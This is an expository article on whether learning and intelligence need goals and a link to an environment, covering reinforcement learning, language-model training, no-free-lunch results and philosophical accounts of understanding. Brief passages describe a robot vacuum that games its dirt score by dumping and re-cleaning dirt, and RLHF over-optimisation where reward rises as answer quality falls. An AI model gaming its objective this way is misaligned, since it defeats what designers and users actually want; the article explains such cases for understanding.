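# Whether learning and intelligence require an agent's goals and a connection to the world

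## What it means to say that learning needs a goal

Learning is a change, caused by experience, that makes a system better at something. Psychologists study it in people and other animals, and computer scientists write programs that learn, which now account for most of what people call artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about whether learning requires a goal. Some argue that nothing is better or worse at anything until somebody says what the goal is, so it is meaningless to talk about learning without one. They often say the same about intelligence. Others think a system can learn a great deal about the world without pursuing any goal.

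A program works through a fixed body of text, predicting each next word. After each prediction, it receives the actual word and adjusts itself so that its prediction would be a little closer another time. A rat in a maze tries one passage, meets a wall, tries another, finds food, and after some days runs straight to it. Both change with experience, and both get better by an obvious measure. The disagreement about whether learning needs a goal starts with what the rat has that the program may lack.

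One answer is that the rat has a goal, so its run has failed if the passage turns out to be empty. Another is that the rat's behaviour changes what it meets next, whereas the program's predictions never change the next line of the text. The rat can also find out from the maze that it was wrong, but the program isn't obviously worse off here, because the text contradicts its predictions all the time.

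A goal here is an outcome that a system's behaviour aims at and can succeed or fail to achieve. The goal requirement is the claim that something counts as learning or intelligence only in relation to a goal. The world requirement is the separate claim that learning or intelligence needs a connection to an environment that can prove the system wrong. An environment is anything that receives a system's actions and returns observations, such as a maze, a simulation or a stream of text.

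### Three readings of the goal requirement

"Learning needs a goal" can be a claim about what the word "learning" means. *Supervised Machine Learning*, a chapter of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook (2023), defines learning as an agent's ability to improve its behaviour on the basis of experience. Improvement requires a standard, and on the definitional reading only a goal can supply one. Richard Sutton, a founder of the reinforcement learning described below, made the same kind of claim about intelligence when he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*). No experiment bears directly on a claim of this kind. We can test it by looking for a case that nearly everyone would call learning but that involves no goal, though a determined defender could still refuse to call it learning.

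The causal reading is that goals make learning possible or improve it. A hungry rat may explore more of a maze than a sated one and so learn more of it. In active learning, a machine learning method, a program selects the examples that would teach it most and then acts to collect them. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, describes a learning agent with a component that proposes actions that look worse in the short run but may reveal something new. The chapter's example is Galileo, who dropped rocks from a tower only to find a better theory of motion.

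Experiments can bear on the causal reading. An experimenter could give two learners the same experience, give only one of them a goal, and compare what they learn. The experience has to be the same because a goal can lead a learner to collect better data, and any benefit might then come from the data rather than from the goal itself. The causal reading is also hard to reconcile with the definitional one, because if nothing without a goal counts as a learner, the experiment's second learner cannot exist.

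Measuring learning also requires a goal. *Learning Issues*, a section of the Poole and Mackworth book, describes two agents, P and N, that see the same set of positive and negative examples. P concludes that the negative cases it has seen are the only negative ones and that everything else is positive. N concludes the reverse. Both correctly classify every example they have seen, but they disagree about every other case. The examples can't show which agent has learned, so someone has to supply a measure of success from outside, usually accuracy on new cases.

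The measurement reading is the easiest to accept and the least exciting, because the measure can belong entirely to the examiner. A system might learn even if nobody could score it, just as people had fevers before anyone had a thermometer. But the readings are easy to confuse. *Learning Issues* says that learning "is defined in terms of improving performance based on some measure" and, directly afterward, that one needs a measure to know whether an agent has learned. The second claim could be true even if the first were false.

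### Whose goal?

The goal might belong to the learning system, to the people who design or use it, or to someone observing it. *Agents Situated in Environments*, also from Poole and Mackworth, covers all three cases. A thermostat acts on a preference for a pleasant room, although it arguably does not know that preference. An agent's preferences are often its designer's, but sometimes an agent acquires goals while it runs. Whether to treat something as having purposes is a modelling assumption. It may be useful to model a drug-sniffing dog as purposive and another dog as just part of the surroundings.

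Designers have to supply a standard of success because most inputs don't indicate whether an outcome is good or bad. A chess program may receive an input indicating that it has checkmated its opponent, but, as Russell and Norvig point out in *Intelligent Agents*, it needs a separate performance standard to register this as a success. They want that standard to be fixed and conceptually outside the agent, so that the agent can't change it to suit its own behaviour. The right standard can be hard to specify. If the designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it cleans up in a shift, it can get top marks by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it again. The designer wanted a clean floor but specified something else, and that mismatch is a separate issue from what the machine itself is pursuing.

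Users can also supply the goal. The first edition of Poole and Mackworth's *Learning Issues* describes a delivery robot whose user rewards it without explaining what the rewards are for. The robot may learn which actions to perform without learning which of their consequences earned the reward. The user's goal shapes what the robot learns, even though the robot need not represent that goal.

To an onlooker, a learner's goals are part of a theory about its behaviour. *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, an article on how to describe learning programs, distinguishes a program we built, whose goals we may know because we put them in, from a person or a stranger's program, for which we have to infer goals that would make sense of the behaviour. A footnote adds that even builders may know only what they meant to put in.

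How strict the goal requirement is depends on whose goal counts. If an observer's goal is enough, the requirement rules out almost nothing, since anyone can pick an outcome and score anything by it. A river that cuts a shorter channel, for example, gets better at reaching the sea. If the goal has to be the system's own, the requirement is strict and may exclude a good deal of what engineers call machine learning. An argument that learning needs a goal in the first sense gives no support to the claim that the goal must be the system's own.

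### How machines learn

What engineers train a machine to do is not necessarily the machine's goal. Understanding why requires a rough knowledge of how training works.

In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer attached. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the training of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The network receives an image and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training procedure then compares this output with the correct label and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that the correct label becomes more probable. Then comes the next image. The feedback specifies what the output should have been, and nothing the network outputs has any effect on which image it sees next. (In unsupervised learning there are no answers at all, and the program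 looks for clusters and regularities in the data.)

Reinforcement learning is closer to the rat. The system observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a number that measures how good the outcome was. It looks for a policy (a rule that gives an action for each history of observations) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Butlin's example is DQN, a 2015 system that learned Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. Nobody told it which joystick move was correct, and a good move might leave the score unchanged even if it was the only way to reach the points.

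DQN copes with this by keeping an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it shifts that estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the left branch of a maze leads through an empty corridor to food worth 10, while the right branch ends at a crumb worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, start every estimate at zero, and let the system correct half of the error each time. On the first run to the left, the turn itself brings no reward and leads to a corridor with an estimate of zero, so the estimate for turning left stays at zero. Walking on to the food produces an error of 10, and the corridor's estimate rises to 5. On the second run, turning left gives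 an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for turning right can never get above 1. After two runs, the system therefore favours turning left, even though the turn itself brings no reward, because it leads to the food.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through both kinds of training, or something close to them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text. Humans don't have to label anything, because the right answer is the token that actually comes next. Butlin notes that pretraining is otherwise very similar to supervised learning, since the model's predictions don't affect what it reads next. When someone uses the finished model to write, however, each token it produces does become part of its input. In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, on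 people's preferences between answers, or on tasks that earn a reward, often by reinforcement learning. OpenAI made an early example, InstructGPT, from its model GPT-3 by rewarding responses that human users would judge to be good. So the program in the opening contrast corresponds to a language model only up to the end of pretraining.

### Why a training objective need not be a goal

Training adjusts a model to improve some quantity, such as the accuracy of its predictions or the reward it collects. This quantity is called the training objective, and researchers often refer to it as the model's goal. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, for instance, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as treating the language model as an agent "whose goal is to maximize a reward model", which is a second model trained to imitate human preferences. The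 word "goal" is harmless as shorthand for the training objective, but the claim that the trained model has that goal needs an argument.

For one thing, the objective shapes the model through the training procedure, and the model need not represent it. Turner makes this point about reward in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If an agent is rewarded for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever routines recognised the trash, went towards it and put it away. This probably produces an agent that goes after trash, and the reward may play no part in what it pursues. The problem of P and N also recurs here. If all the trash in the training yard happened to be paper, then an agent that collects trash, one that collects paper and one that tries to raise its reward would all have earned the same score, so we can't tell from the score which of them we have. None of this rules out a model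 that does pursue its reward, so someone has to check what a given model pursues.

Whether pretraining has a goal, even as shorthand, is disputed. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as a language model's goal, Sutton replied that this is not a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them.

The objective can also differ from what the designers wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, describes over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while the quality of the model's answers peaks and then falls. The model is still improving at the objective, which is only a proxy for what users want.

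A thing's function is what it is for, given its design or the history that selected it, and a thing can have a function without having a goal. The heart has the function of pumping blood and can do it well or badly, but nobody thinks the heart is pursuing anything. According to Butlin, AlexNet likewise has the function of classifying images but no goal. He distinguishes functions from goals in this way on the basis of one theory of what it is to have a goal, and there are rival theories.

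Reward is one way to write down a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, observe that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Reward numbers get their meaning from the preferences they express, and different sets of numbers can express the same preferences. Learning from reward also doesn't guarantee that an animal has a goal. Psychologists test whether a rat has one by, for example, moving the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, they take this as evidence that it had a goal. If it keeps going there, it may only have a habit.

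### The world requirement

Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, argues that an AI can build up knowledge and look after it only as far as it is able to check for itself whether that knowledge is right, a principle close to the world requirement. He was criticizing large hand-built databases that contain sentences such as "Birds have wings" but have no means of checking them. A system may be able to verify only some of its knowledge. The chess computer Deep Blue verified its choice of move by searching through what would follow, but it scored positions using a function that humans had tuned and that it never assessed. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring function.

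The world requirement adds that the check has to come from an environment, which need not be physical. Russell and Norvig count keyboard input and characters on a screen as an environment, and argue in *Intelligent Agents* that what matters is the complexity of the relationship between the agent's behaviour, what it observes and the measure of its performance.

Either requirement could be true while the other is false. Imagine that a program records readings from a barometer and a rain gauge and gradually comes to predict rain, but does nothing with its predictions. If this is learning, and if the program has no goal, then the goal requirement is false. The world requirement could still be true, because the program corrects its predictions daily against the actual weather. Russell and Norvig say much the same of an automated taxi that finds out how quickly it slows on a wet road. They write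 that this sort of learning needs no external performance standard, or needs only the universal one of "making predictions that agree with experiment". A defender of the goal requirement will say that accurate prediction is the goal, but must then explain whose goal it is.

Suppose a program searches for proofs in a fixed system of axioms and remembers which kinds of step have worked, so that it finds proofs faster each month. It has a goal, at least in its designer's sense. It takes in no observations, and it could in principle have worked out on the first day everything it later finds. If this is learning, then learning doesn't require a connection to the world, though it may still require a goal. Sutton made a similar distinction when he told Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is more like planning, whereas the empirical world "has to be learned". But a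 bad step in a proof is still a mistake, and anyone who counts the rules of logic as an environment will say that the program had one from the start.

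## The argument that flexibility, transfer and manipulability need a goal

Many descriptions of learning and intelligence leave out goals. They describe a learner's ability to cope flexibly with new situations, transfer what it learned on one task to another, and manipulate its knowledge as well as recite it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) rely on all three ideas in *Why We Care About Understanding*. They argue that people value understanding because it underlies the ability to succeed flexibly and reliably in many situations. They also expect someone who understands a subject to carry that competence over to new tasks, and they add that a mental model must be simple enough for its owner to manipulate in thought. Yet their definition of understanding doesn't mention goals. It requires only a model that captures how the parts of a subject relate to one another and so helps to predict and compress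 data about it.

*Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) defines a cognitive system as one that learns from individual experience and uses what it learned flexibly to achieve its goals, which must be the system's own. Sutton (2001), in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, took a similar view of knowledge. He thought that, for an AI, knowing how to move around and what a bagel looks like means being able to combine the two in all sorts of ways to achieve whatever goals it has. A hungry system could combine its bagel recogniser with its knowledge of movement to go and eat the bagel. He wanted systems to be able to use their knowledge in several ways, including ways their designers had not expected.

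The goal may be optional in these definitions, or the descriptions without one may be empty. The argument below that they are empty is a rough reconstruction, since no author seems to have put it forward in this form.

1. What separates learning and intelligence from mere change is that they make behaviour flexible, skills transferable and knowledge manipulable.
2. Each of these words is incomplete. One has to ask what the behaviour is flexible for, which tasks the skill transfers to, and who can manipulate the knowledge and to what end.
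3. If any answer will do, the words apply to almost everything, including things that have plainly learned nothing.
4. Only goals that something pursues in a world supply answers that are not arbitrary.
5. So nothing counts as learning, or as intelligence, except in relation to goals that something pursues in a world.

The silly cases that the third step needs are easy to find. A gas can fit any container, which no robot can do, but it hasn't learned anything. Anyone can edit a table of random numbers more freely than a physics textbook, where changing one equation spoils the others that depend on it. A program that learns to play chess also gets better at answering spelling questions with good chess moves, which is a kind of transfer. Nobody has ever wanted to do this second task, but it is a task in the sense that someone could write rules for scoring it.

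### What flexibility is for

The psychologist William James gave an example similar to the gas in his writing of 1890. An air bubble rising through water gets stuck under an upturned jar and stays there. A frog in the same position may get stuck for a while, but it keeps trying things until it finds a way around. James thought this was "the mark and criterion of mentality", and Sutton adopts the idea in his notes, saying that to have a purpose is to vary one's means while the end stays fixed.

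The gas could also be said to have a fixed end, since it always spreads out evenly whatever the shape of the container, but it has only one way of getting there. The frog will go down in order to get up, which the bubble never does. Having more than one way to reach an end seems to be a good account of what people admire in flexible behaviour, and on this account flexibility needs a goal. Someone who didn't know that the frog was trying to reach the surface would have no reason to call its movements flexible rather than erratic.

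Tests of understanding rely on a fixed goal in much the same way. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) adopts the educational psychologist David Perkins's view that people show understanding when they "can think and act flexibly around what they know", and show a lack of it when they can't get beyond rote. An examiner tests for this by giving them an unfamiliar problem. A pupil who gave a different random answer to every problem would show plenty of variety but still fail, because the examiner wants the problem solved. The goal here is the examiner's, though, and the pupil may not care about the problem at all.

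A learner's flexibility has a limit. Knowledge commits a learner to some ways the world might be over others. As *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* points out, this makes the learner less robust across all the worlds it could have been in. The same trade-off has an exact form in machine learning theory.

### Transfer and the no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose there are four mushrooms, each either edible (1) or poisonous (0). There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of the first three and has to predict the fourth.

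Suppose the learner sees the labels 1, 1, 0 for the first three mushrooms. Only two of the 16 labellings fit, 1100 and 1101, so any prediction about the fourth mushroom is right in one and wrong in the other. The same holds for each of the eight patterns that the first three labels can form, so every predictor is right about the fourth mushroom in exactly 8 of the 16 labellings. This is true whether the predictor goes with the majority of the labels it has seen, goes against the majority, or ignores the evidence and always predicts "edible". David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, and computer scientists call them no-free-lunch theorems.

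Averaged over every possible task, nothing transfers from the cases a learner has seen to the ones it hasn't. Anyone who says a learner transfers well must therefore have a narrower range of tasks in mind, and careful authors name that range. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) names both the training domain and the domain that improved in its title. To compare how models behave in the two domains, the paper describes a "goal loop" with four capabilities: forming the right local goal, building a picture of the situation, keeping the larger goal in view when an obstacle comes up, and checking the result. When goal stability breaks down, for instance, the model gets absorbed in a complicated subtask and loses track of a goal it had originally represented correctly.

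This is weak evidence that transfer depends on goals. Office work and programming both consist of pursuing goals, so it isn't surprising if the skills they share are skills of pursuing goals. The result tells us little about transfer between tasks that don't consist of pursuing goals, such as predicting rainfall in one valley after learning to predict it in a neighboring one.

Measuring how far learning transfers requires knowing which tasks are alike, as well as naming them. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026), a proposed scheme for evaluating AI systems, would measure how quickly performance falls as the new task becomes less like the old one. It uses a scale from near to far transfer that the psychologists Barnett and Ceci drew up in 2002.

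### Similarity and the ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved in the 1960s that similarity has the same problem. Suppose there are three swans, A, B and C, and an ugly duckling, D. A class is any selection from the four birds, including none or all of them. Each bird is either in or out, so there are again 16 possible classes.

A and B share every class that contains them both. C and D can each be in or out, so there are 2² = 4 such classes: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. A and D also share four: {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}. The same is true of any two of the birds, so if every class counts equally, a swan has as much in common with the duckling as with another swan.

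It's reasonable to reject {A, D} as a class because its members have nothing in common except being listed together, but doing so means counting some classes for more than others. If only the class of white birds, {A, B, C}, counts, then A and B share one class and A and D share none. A fox would instead count the class of things worth eating, {A, B, C, D}, and treat all four birds alike.

Goals are an obvious source of such weights. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of someone cycling to meet a friend. While planning the route, they can treat the bicycle as an alternative to the bus and ignore its mechanics. Once a tyre goes flat, the mechanics matter. Sutton makes a related point about chairs. A robot with a visual chair detector depends on people to tell it which objects really were chairs. If it can try to sit, it can check for itself and improve its recogniser of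 "sittable things". That category would probably include some tree stumps and exclude doll's-house chairs, because the relevant features are those that affect whether the robot can sit on the object.

Still, neither theorem involves goals. Each assumes that all possibilities are treated equally. One shows that no predictor then beats another, and the other shows that no two birds are then more alike than any other two. A goal can make the treatment unequal, but so might the fact that some features predict others. If we know that a bird is a swan, we can predict a good deal about its diet, eggs and offspring, whereas knowing that it belongs to {A, D} lets us predict nothing. The theorems therefore support the claim that useful prediction and comparison require unequal treatment, but not the further claim that only goals can provide it.

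### Manipulable by whom

Manipulability has the most developed theory of the three concepts. In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. The manipulation is mental, but whether a representation qualifies depends on its practical effects. Søndergaard gives examples in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023). A person who understands logic can use it to test whether a formula is valid or to construct a proof. A man who understands his wife can explain why she was angry when he reorganised the kitchen and work out what to give her for her birthday.

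This account excludes the random table, but without the appeal to a goal that the argument requires. On Wilkenfeld's view, manipulating the representation should put one in a position to manipulate the thing it represents. The table doesn't represent anything, so requiring a connection with the world is enough to exclude it.

The goal becomes more important when there are too many truths to choose from. Søndergaard imagines a farmer who knows what would happen to his plants if he soaked them in coffee for three days and then sent them into orbit around Mars. The information is accurate and he could reason with it freely, but it adds nothing to the understanding he needs to make a living from his plants. Søndergaard concludes that we understand something to the extent that our representation of it serves our interests, and that accuracy is valuable because it makes representations more usable.

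Many philosophers think that accuracy matters in its own right. In one of their cases, which Søndergaard takes from Stephen Grimm, your refrigerator has stopped working. You see that it is unplugged and think that is why. In fact a short circuit broke it, and somebody pulled the plug for fear of fire. Søndergaard can say that your mistaken diagnosis is a poor guide to repairing it. But you would still be wrong about why it stopped even if you were going to throw it out. Søndergaard also allows for intellectual interests and could appeal to your curiosity. That deals with the case but weakens the theory, because people can be curious about almost anything, including coffee-soaked plants in orbit, so curiosity hardly narrows the choice.

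Even if interests determine what counts as understanding, they need not be the interests of the one who understands. Søndergaard ties them to the person making the assessment. In an example from Wilkenfeld, a student has scored 4 on an advanced calculus exam at school. This may count as understanding mathematics if the student is applying for a summer internship, but clearly doesn't if the student is applying for a chair in an elite mathematics department. The student knows and wants the same things in both cases. Similarly, a person with a broken computer may say that Ned the technician understands computers better than Ted the software developer, then say the opposite at work the next day, when the company needs an app.

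Stuart (2025) argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* that pragmatic understanding consists of skills that help one achieve some aims, and that one has to be responsible for having those skills. A radiologist's trained eye for tumours qualifies, because it took effort to acquire and is partly under the radiologist's control, but good eyesight doesn't. Stuart denies that any current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding, though scientists can use algorithms to increase their own. If Stuart is right, it isn't enough for a machine to manipulate representations in the service of a goal. But responsibility and praise are demanding conditions to include in the concept, and they don't follow from the argument about unfilled gaps.

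People who study AI have tended to require less. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, compare two imaginary programs that have no goals and predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations. EQUATION calculates ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. EQUATION still understands falling objects better if understanding consists in having the right model inside. But if understanding consists in what a system can do, the answer depends on the test, since EQUATION does well on times that aren't in the table and LOOK-UP fails on them.

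### Filling the gaps without a goal

LOOK-UP and EQUATION count against the claim that only goals can fill gaps such as "transferable to which tasks?" An examiner can specify the tasks by listing the times to test. The question of which program transfers better then has a definite answer, and neither program needs a goal for the comparison to make sense.

Even without an examiner, a fact about the mushrooms may make one predictor better than another. The no-free-lunch result depends on treating all 16 labellings of the mushrooms as equally likely. Suppose instead that mushrooms growing together tend to be of one kind, so that "all edible" and "all poisonous" each have a probability of 0.15 and the other 14 labellings each have 0.05. The predictor that follows the majority is then right 60% of the time, and the one that goes against it is right 40% of the time. The whole difference comes from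 the cases in which the first three labels agree, because the fourth then matches them three times out of four.

A prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about how likely each possibility is. Many theorists use a prior that favours simple worlds, and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence weights environments this way. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, likewise defines a kind of understanding without goals. A system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to that thing, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of all the data and predicts better than chance. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which large neural networks could memorise random labels but also generalised well when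 the labels were real. Whether the same kind of network succeeded on new cases depended on whether the data had any structure to find.

Researchers also describe this kind of improvement in language models without referring to goals. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "principled understanding" for what emerges when a model stops relying on memorised facts and forms a compact "circuit" that connects them. This is roughly the step from LOOK-UP to EQUATION.

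Defenders of the goal requirement can reply that the choice of tasks already expresses someone's purposes. This is plainly true of exams. The examiner chose those falling times, rather than the spelling questions with chess moves for answers, because of what they wanted to find out. Chen and colleagues wonder whether any test of generalisation requires an evaluator to specify which features are relevant and what should stay the same when other things change. If so, every such test depends on someone's judgement about what matters.

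The reply also has some force against simplicity. What counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. Describe the four mushrooms by whether each one matches the pattern 0101, and "they all match" becomes the simplest possibility, while "all edible" turns into a messy mixture of matches and mismatches. Someone has to choose the vocabulary, and also how much simplicity is worth. Queloz and Beckmann write the aim of a learner who wants to predict future data D with a model M as making this quantity as small as possible:

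L(D | M) + λL(M)

L(M) is the length of the model's description, L(D | M) is the length of the data's description given the model, and λ sets how heavily simplicity counts. They suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer studying one culture may have reason to set it low.

Their example from logic supports the defender's case even better. One can define "and", "or", "not" and the rest using a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). This notation is impractical for everyday reasoning, though finding that one symbol is enough is a discovery for someone who wants to understand the structure of logic. The value of the same compression therefore depends on what one is trying to do.

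But Queloz and Beckmann also give an example that suggests the opposite. The astronomer Tycho Brahe left two decades of planetary observations, and Johannes Kepler reduced them to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by writing them in shorthand. Both methods compress the data, but only Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be next month, and they would do so even if nobody cared where Venus was. Similarly, anyone who chooses to adopt the odd mushroom vocabulary will make worse predictions if real mushrooms tend to be all of one kind.

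The reply rescues at least part of the argument, because some comparisons of learning depend on a purpose. Suppose one program predicts rain correctly 90% of the time and high tides 60% of the time, and another has these figures reversed. A farmer would prefer the first and a fisherman the second, and I doubt there is any further fact about which has learned more. Purposes also matter because every learner has to leave most things out. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) argues that usefulness to an agent pursuing its own goals is perhaps the most critical quality of knowledge, since no human can represent more than a tiny fraction of the universe's regularities.

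A third program that gets 95% on both beats the other two whatever weight one gives to rain and tides. And if the program the farmer prefers began the year at 50% on each, it has improved at both, so one can see that it has learned something without knowing about farming. A defender of the argument might count accurate prediction as a goal, but whether the predictions match the weather doesn't depend on what anyone prefers.

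The word "tall" is incomplete in a similar way. A man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, and people choose the comparison to suit what they are doing, but his height doesn't depend on their goals. "Useful" is different, because a thing can't be useful without serving somebody's purpose. The argument needs flexibility, transfer and manipulability all to depend on a purpose in this way, and I think only flexibility clearly does, at least in James's sense of varying the means to a fixed end. Transfer is more like tallness, because once someone has named two tasks, it is a matter of fact whether practice on one improves the score on the other. Manipulability could be either kind, since Wilkenfeld includes "useful" in the definition, but the difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION is in the programs themselves.

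The reply relies on the purposes of examiners, farmers and physicists. If those purposes are enough, the gas qualifies again, because a company might want something that fills packaging of any shape. The river that cuts a shorter channel to the sea qualifies just as easily. The defender can exclude the gas by requiring that the goals be the system's own, but then the examiner's purposes no longer count and the reply fails.

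It is also hard to say when a goal is a system's own, especially if observers ascribe goals to agents. The computer scientist Allen Newell held that they do, in a passage quoted in *Knowledge Level Modeling of Agents, Organizations and Technologies*. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes basing the theory of learning on goals without assuming a fixed, lasting agent that has them, partly because biologists find learning at every scale from cells to ecosystems. That would keep the link between learning and goals but make it harder to say whose goals they are.

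The argument supports the need for a world better than the need for a goal. The majority predictor won because of how mushrooms grow, and no goal could have made it win if they had grown differently. But this doesn't show that a connection to the world is required, because a program with the majority rule built in would do well among those mushrooms even if it never found out whether any of its predictions were wrong.

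## Definitions of learning tested against examples

A program with the majority rule built in predicts mushrooms well, but few people would say it learned to, because its designer supplied the rule. Other cases are less clear. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a list of more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Only some of them mention goals. If learning needs a goal by definition, those should classify ordinary cases better than the rest.

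Here are six cases to test the definitions on. A student memorises the answers to twenty old exam questions without understanding them. A thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room falls below 19 degrees. An image classifier sorts photographs after training, with its weights fixed. Someone lifts weights for three months and grows bigger muscles. A reader picks up a fact that will never be useful. A pianist practises a passage with a wrong note in it until the wrong note comes automatically.

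Most people would say that the student, the reader and the pianist have learned something, that the thermostat and the muscles haven't, and that the classifier learned during training but isn't learning now. Anyone who proposes a definition that contradicts these judgments needs to give a reason.

### Learning as doing better

In *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave the best-known definition of learning that mentions performance. He defined learning as changes in a system that are adaptive in the sense that they let it do the same task, or another from the same population of tasks, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time". This definition involves a goal, because doing a task better presupposes some standard for doing it well. But it requires hardly any connection to the world. It doesn't mention experience or an environment, so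 a computer would count as learning when an engineer fits a faster chip.

Simon's test counts a change as learning if it lets a system do the same task better next time. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, objected that he will shave better with a new razor blade, but changing the blade is not an instance of learning. Muscle growth also passes the test, because the lifter can lift the same weight more easily next time.

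Scott also thought the definition left too much out. He told his readers that by the end of the sentence they would have learned that he was born on a Tuesday. They did learn it, though it is hard to think of any task it would help with. He thought facts that seem useless should still count, because their usefulness may not be settled yet. A visitor to a strange town notices the public library, which is no use to her until somebody stops her and asks the way there. If learning required usefulness, whether she had learned anything when she noticed the library would depend on somebody asking her about it later.

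Computer scientists usually quote the definition of learning in Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook. It says that a program learns from experience E, relative to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if E improves its performance at those tasks as measured by P (reported in Kodelja, 2019, *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*). For a program that learns checkers, T is playing checkers, P is its ability to win, and E could be games it plays against itself. This rules out improvement from the faster chip, which isn't experience. The environment can be very limited, though, because a program that plays itself encounters only the rules of the game and its own moves.

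Mitchell's definition makes learning relative to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, which solves a puzzle about Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s. Scott notes that when the program trained against weak opponents, it got better at beating them and worse at beating strong ones. Under Simon's definition, it is unclear whether this counts as learning, since both are tasks from the same population. Under Mitchell's, the program learned as measured by its play against weak opponents, but not as measured by its play against strong ones.

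But the performance measure P can be anything. If P is the number of games lost, a program that plays worse every week is learning. Someone has to specify a measure before asking whether the program has learned, but neither the program nor anyone else has to want a high score on it. The definition is therefore much closer to saying that measuring learning requires a standard than that learning requires a goal. Mitchell wrote about computer programs, but if we extend the definition to people, muscle growth counts as learning, with lifting as the task T, the heaviest weight lifted as P, and three months at the gym as the experience E.

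### Learning as serving the learner's aims

In *Learning as Goal-Driven Inference*, Michalski and Ram define learning as "the goal-directed transformation of knowledge". A learner starts with its own learning goals, some input, background knowledge and a set of operations such as generalising, explaining and predicting. It applies these operations to the input, the background knowledge or both until it has new knowledge that satisfies the goals, and then it stores the result. Since the learner may work on background knowledge alone, learning does not require a new connection to the world.

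They call learning goals a necessary component of any learning process. They argue that a learner with a reasonable amount of background knowledge could draw endless inferences from any input. Most would be true but useless, and researchers have found that adding more learned material can make a system perform worse. Something therefore has to select what to infer and keep.

This shows that an efficient learner needs a way of selecting what to store, but a system that stores a lot of rubbish could still be learning. The finding that learning can make performance worse only makes sense if learning and improvement are different things, because Simon's definition doesn't count a change that makes a system worse at its tasks as learning.

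This theory's goals can also be very undemanding. Michalski and Ram let a system's designers or users supply them. A program that builds decision trees (charts of questions for classifying examples) has a learning goal that is implicit in what it can do, though they say it doesn't really know what it is trying to learn or why. The most general goal in their scheme is to store any input and anything plausible that follows from it, so even the reader who takes in Scott's birthday satisfies a goal.

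*On Rationality and Learning* (Doyle, 1988) proposes a stricter theory, in which learning is interpreting experience by making rational changes to one's mental state or operation. A change is rational if it has the highest expected value given the agent's beliefs and preferences. Michalski had earlier defined learning as "constructing or modifying representations of what is being experienced", which doesn't mention goals. Doyle thought this profoundly mistaken, because some experiences, such as the shape of the 20,000th tree leaf a person sees, aren't worth memorising. On Doyle's view, the student learns only if the exam answers were worth memorising.

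Doyle's examples make a good case that people should be choosy about what they learn. Most people who buy a camera want to know how to use it and would only be slowed down by a lecture on how it works. But it doesn't follow that those who sit through the lecture learn nothing. Doyle also mentions Penelope in the *Odyssey*, who kept her suitors waiting by weaving slowly. It would have been irrational for her to get faster, but if her fingers had got faster anyway, she would still have learned to weave faster.

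### Learning without a goal

Scott's own definition deliberately leaves out purpose. He defines learning as "the organization of experience", meaning any process in which a system builds a retrievable representation of its past interactions with its environment. "Retrievable" means that the system itself can find and interpret the representation. The new razor blade doesn't meet this definition, and neither do muscles, which grow with exercise but form no representation of it.

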